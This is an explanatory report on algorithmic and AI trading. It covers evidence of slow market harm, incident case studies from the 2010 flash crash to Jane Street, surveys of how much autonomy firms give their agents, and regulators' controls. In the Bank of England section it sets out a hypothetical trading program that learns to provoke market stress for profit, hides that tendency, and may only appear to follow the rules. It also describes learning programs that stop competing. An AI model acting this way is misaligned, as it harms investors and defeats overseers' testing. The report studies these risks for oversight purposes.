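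They tested this on stock analysts, who forecast the earnings of several companies at once. For each analyst and horizon, they calculated R², the share of the differences between companies' actual earnings that the forecasts explained. The data include more than 65 million such values from 1983 to 2017. After 2000, R² rose from about 60% to 70% for forecasts one year ahead and fell from about 40% to 30% for forecasts five years ahead.

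Many other things changed over those years, so the researchers also studied StockTwits, a social network for investors that started in 2009 and attracted users to some companies sooner than to others. They measured an analyst's exposure by how many users followed the companies the analyst covered. Users rarely changed which companies they followed after joining, so this number mostly reflected the network's growth rather than news about a company. As exposure increased, forecasts less than a year ahead improved, and forecasts more than two years ahead worsened by a similar amount. The change was larger for analysts who covered many companies and so had less time for each, as the theory predicts.

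The forecasters in this study were people, so it did not measure the effect of trading programs. The operators of such programs may still contribute to the result. Investment firms were spending close to $2 billion on such data by 2020, and a five-year forecast is of little use in a program that earns its profit over days or weeks.

Long-term information matters more than short-term information for deciding where capital should go. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* gives the example of climate risk, where capital can leave exposed industries only as quickly as prices reflect the risk. In a follow-up paper, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard find that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors have better long-term information, especially if the companies' managers care a lot about the current share price. Worse long-term forecasts could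 therefore reduce such investment.

In a doctoral dissertation, Yan (2019) found that when a company's shares had more algorithmic trading, its investment responded less to its share price and its operating results later deteriorated. If the trading caused this, it would be slow damage to the wider economy. But algorithmic traders may be more active in the shares of companies that are about to run into trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

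### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence that pricing programs can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public database. Pricing software that could learn became widely available to them in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined how profit margins changed.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that chose the software might have been heading for higher margins anyway. To account for this, they predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand, which mostly reflected a decision at head office.

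Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had just been better at judging demand, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted, so a three-month trial would have missed it. That delay would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other.

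Securities markets differ in ways that should make this harder. Petrol stations compete mainly with others nearby, while a trading firm almost anywhere can offer a better price for a share within a fraction of a second. A petrol station also knows which rival cut its price, whereas orders on a stock exchange are usually anonymous. Share prices move constantly for reasons unrelated to competition, and the simulated execution programs needed very stable prices to detect each other's orders. The closest financial parallel to petrol stations is probably a bond that only a few dealers quote, where customers have to ask each dealer for a price.

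### Funds that say they are run by AI

Investment funds are one of the few cases where outsiders can see which traders are labelled as AI-driven. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. It warned that AI-driven funds might sell together in a crisis.

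Frequent trading hurts a fund's own investors first. Trading in London costs about 3 basis points (0.03%) per trade, so selling and replacing every share each month costs 24 × 0.03% = 0.72% a year, compared with 0.06% for a fund that does so once a year. The fund that trades monthly will lose customers unless it chooses shares considerably better than its rivals do.

Not all AI-powered funds trade heavily. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found in 2022 that AI-powered US mutual funds had lower trading costs than similar funds run by people. Few funds are labelled AI-powered, and the label can mean anything from a model that ranks shares for a manager to a program that makes every decision. Similar trades by two of these funds are weak evidence of shared algorithms, since both may be following the same index or reacting to the same news.

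### What market data cannot show

None of these studies could identify a learning trader on a securities exchange. Hendershott and colleagues counted messages, which also increase when people use ordinary programs to split up orders. Aquilina and colleagues knew which firm had sent each message but not how its program had generated it. Goldstein says a main reason for studying learning traders in simulations is the lack of data on who uses which algorithm.

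Even speed is hard to infer from public data. When Ibikunle and colleagues applied their method to Paris, where records identify fast traders directly, a model trained on 2009 data still had some predictive power in 2017. But once they removed market-wide changes and lasting differences between stocks, the model explained only 0.12% of the variation in fast supply and 0.34% in fast demand. The method is good at identifying which stocks attract fast traders but much weaker at identifying when a particular stock attracts more of them, which matters for any claim about damage that builds up over time.

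Collusion among learning traders would be even harder to detect. If it raised spreads by 10% while better technology lowered them by 15%, trading would still become about 6% cheaper. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know when firms adopted learning programs and compare their markets with similar ones where firms had not. In Germany, researchers could infer the adoption dates from petrol stations' behaviour because every price was public and linked to a named station.

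The slow costs measured so far can all arise without a program that has its own goal. Firms compete to be fastest and trade ahead of informed investors to make a profit. The higher petrol margins benefited the stations that had bought the software, and it was human analysts who neglected the long term.

Market data couldn't rule out such a program either, because they include orders but not the reasons for them. A program that gave up profit to pursue another aim would look like one with a poor strategy, or one offsetting a risk its firm had taken in another market. The firm could distinguish these cases more easily, since it knows the objective it set and all the positions it holds.

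## Case reports: what went wrong, how long it lasted and who stopped it

Investigators of a failure can sometimes obtain information missing from market data, such as a program's settings, its code and the warnings its operators missed. Their reports let us ask what the operator told the system to do, whether the system did it, how long the harm built up, and what ended it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

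On 6 May 2010, with markets already falling over the European debt crisis, a US mutual fund company hedged its shares by using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report on the crash, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

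Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Barclays supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings, according to newspaper coverage quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

The 9% rule increased sales when trading was heavy, on the assumption that the market could then absorb them. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts, then began selling them and rapidly trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts.

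The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that just before the pause, the price had dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the sale had begun, the E-mini was close to its earlier level.

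The program followed its operator's instructions and kept following them after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts when prices hit their low. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices rose quickly. Its selling therefore can't explain the crash by itself. A shortage of buyers also contributed. By 2:45 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

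Safety features caused some of the shortage. Many market makers in individual shares used programs that stopped trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check for errors. This protected each firm but removed buyers when other investors needed them. Some customers' orders were then filled at placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the real price to satisfy exchange rules, and shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

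In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied records that linked every E-mini trade over four days to an account. They concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but worsened it by selling to the last available buyers ahead of slower traders. They think such crashes probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources, so this case is weak evidence of lasting damage.

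Kirilenko and colleagues were more concerned about ordinary days. High-frequency firms also take the last orders at a given price when markets are calm, which makes it more expensive for slower market makers to keep offering to trade. The slower market makers may respond by holding smaller positions, leaving the market less able to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't measure this cost because the futures regulator had closed academics' access to the data.

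### Knight Capital: an old routine on one server

The program in the flash crash followed a bad instruction, whereas Knight Capital's followed one the firm had abandoned years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault step by step. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its routines, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the share counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

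In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, that server received customers' orders with the setting switched on. It ran Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders for trades it had already completed.

Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and another $3.15 billion in short positions. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, slightly above the early estimate of $440 million.

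Several safeguards could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The screen that staff used to monitor positions didn't show the limits. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

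Knight's staff eventually stopped the orders. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors were affected less. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

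Knight bore most of the loss itself. It had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send faulty orders. The faulty routine had been on the servers for seven years before the 45-minute failure.

### Portfolio insurance before October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for pension funds and other large investors that wanted to gain from a rising market but limit their losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much of the portfolio to hold in shares at each market level, which meant selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. A typical model required selling more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall in the market.

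The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) investigated the role of portfolio insurance in the crash of 19 October 1987. The amount of money under this strategy more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion. Pension funds that adopted it usually bought more shares, because they expected they could sell quickly if the market fell. This helped push prices up, so the strategy added to the boom as well as to the later selling.

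On 14 October, the US government reported a larger trade deficit than investors had expected, and members of Congress proposed a tax change that would discourage takeovers. Share prices fell about 10% in three days. According to their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion (20% of $60 billion) by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, an adviser told one client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

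Other traders knew how the models worked and could see that the insurers had fallen behind, so they had a reason to sell first and buy back later at lower prices. On Monday, three insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

Each model produced the instructions its designers intended. The strategy failed because it depended on the market absorbing the sales, a reasonable assumption for one fund but not for many selling at once. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". The strategy harmed other investors and failed the clients it was supposed to protect, since much of the selling on their behalf came too late.

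No limit in the models ended the crash. The task force credits the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with restoring confidence and supplying cash when traders feared that an investment bank or a clearing house might fail. A clearing house guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay, so if one had failed, losses could have spread well beyond the stock market.

How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is unclear, and the task force gave it more weight than other reports did. One group of mutual funds accounted for about a quarter of New York trading in the first half-hour on Monday. London shares had fallen 10% by midday in London, before New York opened. Portfolio insurance was also only partly automated, because people still decided whether to follow the models. It is better evidence about the effect of many investors sharing a rule than about machines making their own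 decisions.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

From 6 to 9 August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. They used models to buy shares that looked likely to do well and sell short shares that looked likely to do badly, which should have protected them from a general fall in the market. By the end of that week, a major Renaissance Technologies fund was down 8.7% for the month, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

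Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that at least one large fund had to raise cash or reduce its borrowing, possibly because of losses in an unrelated market. Its sales hurt other funds with similar positions, which then had to sell as well.

A hypothetical fund has $100 of its own money, owns $400 of shares and has sold another $400 short. Its lenders allow total positions of up to eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall 1% and those it has sold short rise 1%, it loses $8 and has $92 left. Its limit is now $736, but its positions still total $800, so it must sell $32 of the shares it owns and buy back $32 of those it sold short. Those trades push prices further in the direction that caused the loss.

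Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' actual positions, so they simulated simple strategies that such funds might use. Three of these bought shares that were cheap relative to a company's assets, earnings or cash flow. All three lost money steadily during July, which suggests that somebody was already closing similar positions. From prices within each day, Khandani and Lo inferred a brief wave of forced selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m.

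They also simulated a basic market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen relative to others and sells those that have risen. The strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money that week. They conclude that real market makers reduced their capital from 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the funds that had to sell.

Many of the strategies recovered sharply on 10 August. In this account, the losses ended as the forced selling eased, and no regulator stopped them. The simulations suggest, however, that funds kept reducing their positions until the end of the year. It is unknown when the similar positions first built up, and the signs of trouble in July were clear only in hindsight.

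If the reconstruction is right, the losses came from borrowing and from the similarity between funds, so the models could have worked as designed and still produced them. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and all the evidence for it indirect. They had once thought that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even those directly involved had fully understood it.

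### Two Sigma: models that an employee could change

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to make investment decisions for its clients. In January 2025 it settled charges that it had failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in those models and had broken a rule protecting whistleblowers. According to the SEC (2025), it repaid clients $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

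In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a developer at Two Sigma, secretly changed at least fourteen of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, Wu told the firm that the models produced original forecasts, but his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against him the same day the SEC announced its case.

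Copied forecasts do harm because a firm that combines several models expects each to add new information. If a firm gives four models equal weight and one is secretly a copy of another, the copied forecast gets half the weight instead of a quarter, and the firm bets more heavily on it than it intended. The SEC says Two Sigma's clients bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations that differed from the firm's strategies, and that some clients lost at least $165 million.

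The changes at Two Sigma allegedly continued for 21 months, while Knight's faulty trading lasted 45 minutes. Knight's staff could see an enormous position growing as soon as the market opened. The harm at Two Sigma was somewhat worse investment decisions, which are hard to distinguish from bad luck. One safeguard would have been to require a second person to approve any change a developer made to a live model.

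### Jane Street in India

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred the US trading firm Jane Street from the Indian market, accusing it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, SEBI alleged that Jane Street bought large amounts of the banks' shares and futures to support the index while using options to bet against it.

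According to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), SEBI's case covers 21 days between January 2023 and May 2025 on which options expired. The article also gives SEBI's figures for the firm's Indian trading from January 2023 to March 2025, in crore (1 crore is 10 million):

| Market | Profit or loss (₹ crore) |
|---|---|
| Index options | +44,358 |
| Stock futures | −7,208 |
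| Index futures | −191 |
| Shares | −288 |
| Total | +36,671 |

The total is about $4.3 billion. SEBI considers ₹4,843 crore, or about $567 million, to be unlawful gains.

The alleged scheme resembles what the simulated trader did when it gave up some profit on its trades to move a benchmark and gain more on contracts linked to it. But losses on shares and futures alongside gains on options don't prove manipulation, because a firm that hedges its options with shares and futures will often lose on one position when it gains on the other.

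Jane Street denies the charge. It cites two 2024 reviews, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options, and both advised against taking the matter further. The reviews covered 16 and 17 months of the 27-month period in SEBI's order. Jane Street says SEBI began another investigation after a complaint from a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates.

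Jane Street deposited the $567 million and SEBI lifted the ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by September 2025, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). By then the firm had asked the tribunal to make SEBI hand over trading records and internal documents. SEBI argues that it has already supplied everything it relied on, and that the identities of the firm's trading partners are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of collusion.

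Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal postponed its decision on the documents. That decision will determine only which documents Jane Street may see. SEBI said its investigation was still under way, so whether the firm manipulated the index remained unresolved.

Even if SEBI is right, the scheme would explain only a small part of individual investors' losses. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents* cites SEBI research showing that 91% of individuals who traded futures and options in the 2025 financial year lost money. Together they lost more than ₹100,000 crore that year alone, over twenty times the gains that SEBI calls unlawful.

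In September 2026, SEBI took action against two related Indian firms over a similar scheme, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). SEBI said the firms had used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid stocks and profit on options. As in the Jane Street case, SEBI accused the firms of choosing the strategy and didn't claim that an autonomous program devised it.

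### How the cases compare

| Case | What the operator wanted | Whether the system did it | How long the harm built up | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | To sell at 9% of trading volume | Yes | 13 minutes | A five-second trading pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | To fill customers' orders | No, it repeated trades it had completed | 45 minutes | The firm's staff |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | To sell as prices fell | Only partly, for lack of buyers | Months of growth, then four trading days | Help from the central bank |
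| Quantitative funds, 2007 | To profit from differences between shares | Probably | Unknown, then a few weeks of selling | Forced selling eased |
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 (alleged) | To combine original forecasts | No, an employee had changed the models | 21 months | The changes stopped in August 2023 |
| Jane Street, 2023–25 (denied) | Not public | Not known | 21 days over more than two years | The regulator's ban |

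Human-set limits helped in some of these cases and did harm in others. Portfolio insurers sold to limit their clients' losses, the funds of 2007 probably sold to limit their borrowing, and market makers' programs stopped trading in 2010 to protect their firms. These rules left too few buyers. The five-second pause in 2010 worked better because it applied to every trader in the E-mini at once and gave new buyers time to arrive. Knight's position limit failed because no program enforced it.

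The cases are a poor guide to how common slow damage is, because an investigation needs a trigger, such as a crash, a failing firm or a complaint. Each year, the races for speed described earlier cost investors an estimated ten times what Knight lost, but a firm can win them without breaking any rule. A regulator that does investigate may miss slow harm or see manipulation where there was none. In India, two reviews reportedly cleared trading that a third investigation then treated as grounds for a ban.

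None of the six cases provides evidence that a machine had a goal of its own. This conclusion is firmest for the 2010 sale and for Knight, where investigators knew what the programs were programmed to do and could explain how the harm followed. Knight's router placed millions of unwanted orders, but it was only repeating one old routine. The code used by Jane Street and the funds of 2007 is secret, but the ordinary pursuit of profit is enough to explain what they did or allegedly did.

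Two Sigma comes closest, because its trading served an aim the firm had not set, which according to the SEC was Wu's wish for higher pay. To tell whether the aim came from a person or from the models, the firm would have had to compare the models with the versions it had approved. That comparison is easy for code a person has edited, but less useful for a model that keeps learning after approval, because such a model is supposed to change.

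## Surveys and supervision: how much freedom deployed traders have

Firms rarely publish how their trading systems work, so most of what outsiders know about how much freedom these systems have comes from surveys and conversations with supervisors.

### What British firms report

The latest detailed figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms took part and 86% of them used AI. Most of the detailed findings cover only the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire.

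Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. For agents with more freedom, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, even counting planned uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

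Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. Even if the 105 had been a random sample of the sector, which they weren't, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The percentage also counts every firm equally, so it doesn't show whether the firms with broadly autonomous agents are small insurers or some of the country's largest traders. Size matters because the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones.

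The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that 55% of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. If every firm had 50 uses for AI and made one of them fully autonomous, only 2% of uses would be fully autonomous, but every firm would have one. The two surveys therefore don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

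In 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In 2026, the Bank and the FCA asked firms about systems from outside suppliers, which made up 53% of the most important systems. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

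### What trading firms report

These surveys cover the whole financial sector, including firms that hardly trade. For its 2025 report, the Bank also talked to people at firms that trade with their own money and at computer-driven hedge funds. These firms have used statistics for decades and now also use decision trees and neural networks, mainly to forecast prices. They had found no technique that generally beat the others, or even their older strategies. They mostly used neural networks inside rule-based systems with some human involvement.

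Some of these firms were experimenting with networks that decide for themselves what to buy, when and how much. Training such a network takes far more data than training one to forecast prices, because it has to learn what to do in many situations. Good data are scarce in many markets, and a network may behave unexpectedly when conditions differ from those in its training.

An earlier survey by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, gave a similar picture of firms that trade with their own money. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) reports that the surveyed firms commonly used machine learning, but mostly simple regressions on order-book data and recent prices. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

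According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades by itself. This probably means that people still choose what to trade, or approve the rules that choose. It can't mean that a person approves every order, since JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs both sell execution algorithms to clients.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, six of them (30%) used AI agents in their business, and another 25% were running pilots. The uses included some trading-related activities.

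A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, produced a much higher figure for autonomy than the British results, but different definitions could explain most of the gap. CIO Dive reports that the survey found agents at 62% of financial firms, and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the 2% that reported broad autonomy in the UK. An agent that can refund a customer up to $50 without asking, for example, has some autonomy but not broad autonomy.

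### What self-reports leave out

A firm can report only what its staff know. A supplier may update a model without explaining the change. According to the SEC, Two Sigma didn't know for 21 months that one of its own developers was altering its models.

The answers also depend on what a firm counts as an AI agent. A market maker trained by Q-learning uses no language model, so a firm might leave it out. The firm might also leave out a program that follows written rules, although such a program can take part in the race for speed, the clearest measured case of slow damage.

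The amount of freedom a program has is a poor guide to the risk. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the programs could only choose among 15 order sizes, yet they still learned to stop competing. An operator could truthfully describe such a program as acting within set restrictions. A supervisor would learn more by asking what the program maximises, over what horizon, whether it keeps learning from live trades, and over what period the firm judges which versions to keep.

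Surveys are better at showing which suppliers firms share. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of firms' relationships with cloud providers, and the three largest AI model providers accounted for 54% of relationships with model providers. Worldwide, 76% of the financial firms in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) used OpenAI models. Errors in a widely used model could affect many firms at once. But in Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling came from similar risk rules, and adding suppliers didn't reduce it. Supplier figures can't show whether firms' rules would make them sell at the same time.

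### Two imaginary traders

The Bank of England has examined autonomous trading in unusual detail. Its Financial Policy Committee is responsible for spotting risks to the financial system as a whole. In May 2024, committee member Jonathan Hall, a former trader, asked what would happen if neural networks chose trading strategies as well as carrying them out. He described two imaginary programs, Val and Flo.

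Val estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. It does better than people for years, so investors move their money to Val and similar programs, and human traders leave the market. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, and funds have to borrow more to keep their returns up. Prices become more accurate, but the market now depends on one way of valuing assets. Then something happens that wasn't in the training data.

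Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that almost collapsed in 1998. Its risk calculations had left out periods as turbulent as 1987. Val's story ends suddenly, but the damage builds over years as borrowing grows and other kinds of trader disappear. Hall accepts that programs with different data and horizons might keep the market diverse, and calls the expectation that they won't an intuition.

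Flo predicts what other traders will do. It earns most when prices swing widely, so it may learn to make a shock worse. It would have no opportunity to do so on an ordinary day, so even a long record of good behaviour would not reveal this.

Hall suggests training such programs on the market's rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. Firms would then have to test whether a program has learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught. They would also need to run stress tests to expose any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, and to repeat those tests because a program that keeps learning can change after it passes.

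Flo amplifies shocks only because doing so is profitable, so it has no goal of its own. Hall also suggests that programs that learn alongside one another could change each other's reward functions, which would come closer to giving them goals of their own. But in the research Hall cites for this, a program takes into account how its actions will affect what its rival learns. It can change the rival's policy this way, but the rival's reward stays as the designer wrote it.

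In April 2025 the whole committee adopted the warning about Flo. According to the Bank's report that month, advanced models might learn that market stress increases their profits and then act to make such stress more likely.

Whether that would pay depends on how much one trader can move the market. Suppose a program earns $1 million on a normal day and $10 million on a day of stress, and can spend $500,000 on heavy selling to unsettle other investors. If the selling raises the chance of stress from 1% to 5%, the expected gain is 0.04 × $9 million = $360,000, which is less than the cost. If it raises the chance to 10%, the expected gain is $810,000, which exceeds the cost. A limit on the program's position would help by reducing both its influence on the market and its profit from stress.

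The program would also have to discover the strategy. If 1% of days are stressful, live trading would provide only two or three examples a year, so the program would probably need to train in a simulator that responds to its orders. Neither Hall nor the committee gave an example of this behaviour from a real market, and Hall stressed that the risks concerned possible future systems.

### From a thought experiment to policy

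In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no risk to the financial system as a whole from AI in markets at the time. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually raise it with the firms first and then with other regulators, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that a "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April 2026. In the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, she accepted that the risks could rise rapidly but said firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the system. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial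 System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations and that its work with other countries would focus on herding, in which traders worsen a fall by all selling together.

In a June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether operators could build public policy aims into their agents' objectives. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential change of approach for the Bank, which had for years considered existing rules sufficient.

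Breeden combined two problems when she warned that agents' objectives might drift from their "original goals or public policy objectives". An agent that drifted from its original goal would have a goal of its own, and there is no known case of this in a market. An agent that maximises its firm's profit departs from public policy objectives immediately, without any drift. The evidence for this second problem is much stronger, and requiring every firm to build public aims into its agents' objectives would address it directly.

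The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) treated AI trading as a less immediate risk than cyberattacks and found the evidence for some of its dangers more speculative. Firms still struggled to predict what autonomous systems would do and to set reliable limits on them. But if AI begins to beat older models in tests, firms may start to rely on it directly for trading decisions. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked whether regulators could then see and contain the combined behaviour of many firms' systems.

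The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which agents built on language models manage portfolios. The project should help to show which features of the agents' design lead to herding. It could also provide evidence about slow damage if the simulation covered several years and let wrong prices affect companies' borrowing costs.

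In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important parts of finance to be limited. According to Business Quarter, it also noted that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which might leave firms and regulators less time to respond even if every system did what its operator intended.

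CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns in November, warning that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. In a Fed survey published a few days earlier, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their reasons were cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices, so the survey is weak evidence about trading programs.

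### The case for waiting

Hall thinks trading firms are right to be cautious, and notes that they have their own reasons for sharing many of the regulators' worries. But those reasons apply to erratic programs that could lose the firm money, not to a program that earns steady profits at other people's expense.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Several said that firms could no longer check complex models by trying to understand their inner workings, and should put more effort into testing and monitoring them and limiting what they can do. None of the meetings was specifically for trading firms, though large international banks, which trade on a large scale, attended one of them.

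Some officials are also in no hurry to write new rules. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, and did not ask for new ones. The FCA's *Mills Review*, which looked mainly at services for consumers, argues against rushing to write rules. It also expects the risk to shift from single firms to the whole system as firms hand over more decisions. Hong Kong's regulator wants firms to set clear objectives for their agents, define what each agent may do and be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

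Waiting is sensible if the harm would show soon after it began, as it probably would with a program that placed wild orders. But at the German petrol stations, margins rose only about a year after competitors had adopted pricing software.

### The limits on live systems

The main legal limits apply whether or not a trading program learns. Programs that learn fall under the broad definition of algorithmic trading in the European markets authority's briefing of February 2026, so they have to meet the same requirements as programs with written rules. Those requirements come mostly from EU standards that took effect in 2018. In the US, the most important limit is the Market Access Rule of 2010, which the SEC found Knight Capital had violated.

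| Control | What firms or exchanges do | Time scale | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | Block orders with unusual prices or sizes | Fractions of a second | Many small, correctly priced orders |
| Position and loss limits | Cap what a program can hold or lose | Seconds to a day | Harm that is profitable, or that comes from many firms together |
| Testing | Try out a program before launch and after major changes | Before launch, then reviews each year | Behaviour that develops later or depends on rivals' programs |
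| Surveillance | Search a firm's own trades for signs of manipulation | About a day | New methods, and patterns that involve several firms |
| Kill switch | Cancel all of a firm's open orders | Seconds, once somebody decides to use it | Harm that nobody has noticed |
| Circuit breakers | Pause trading after a large price move | Minutes, or the rest of the day | Gradual changes |

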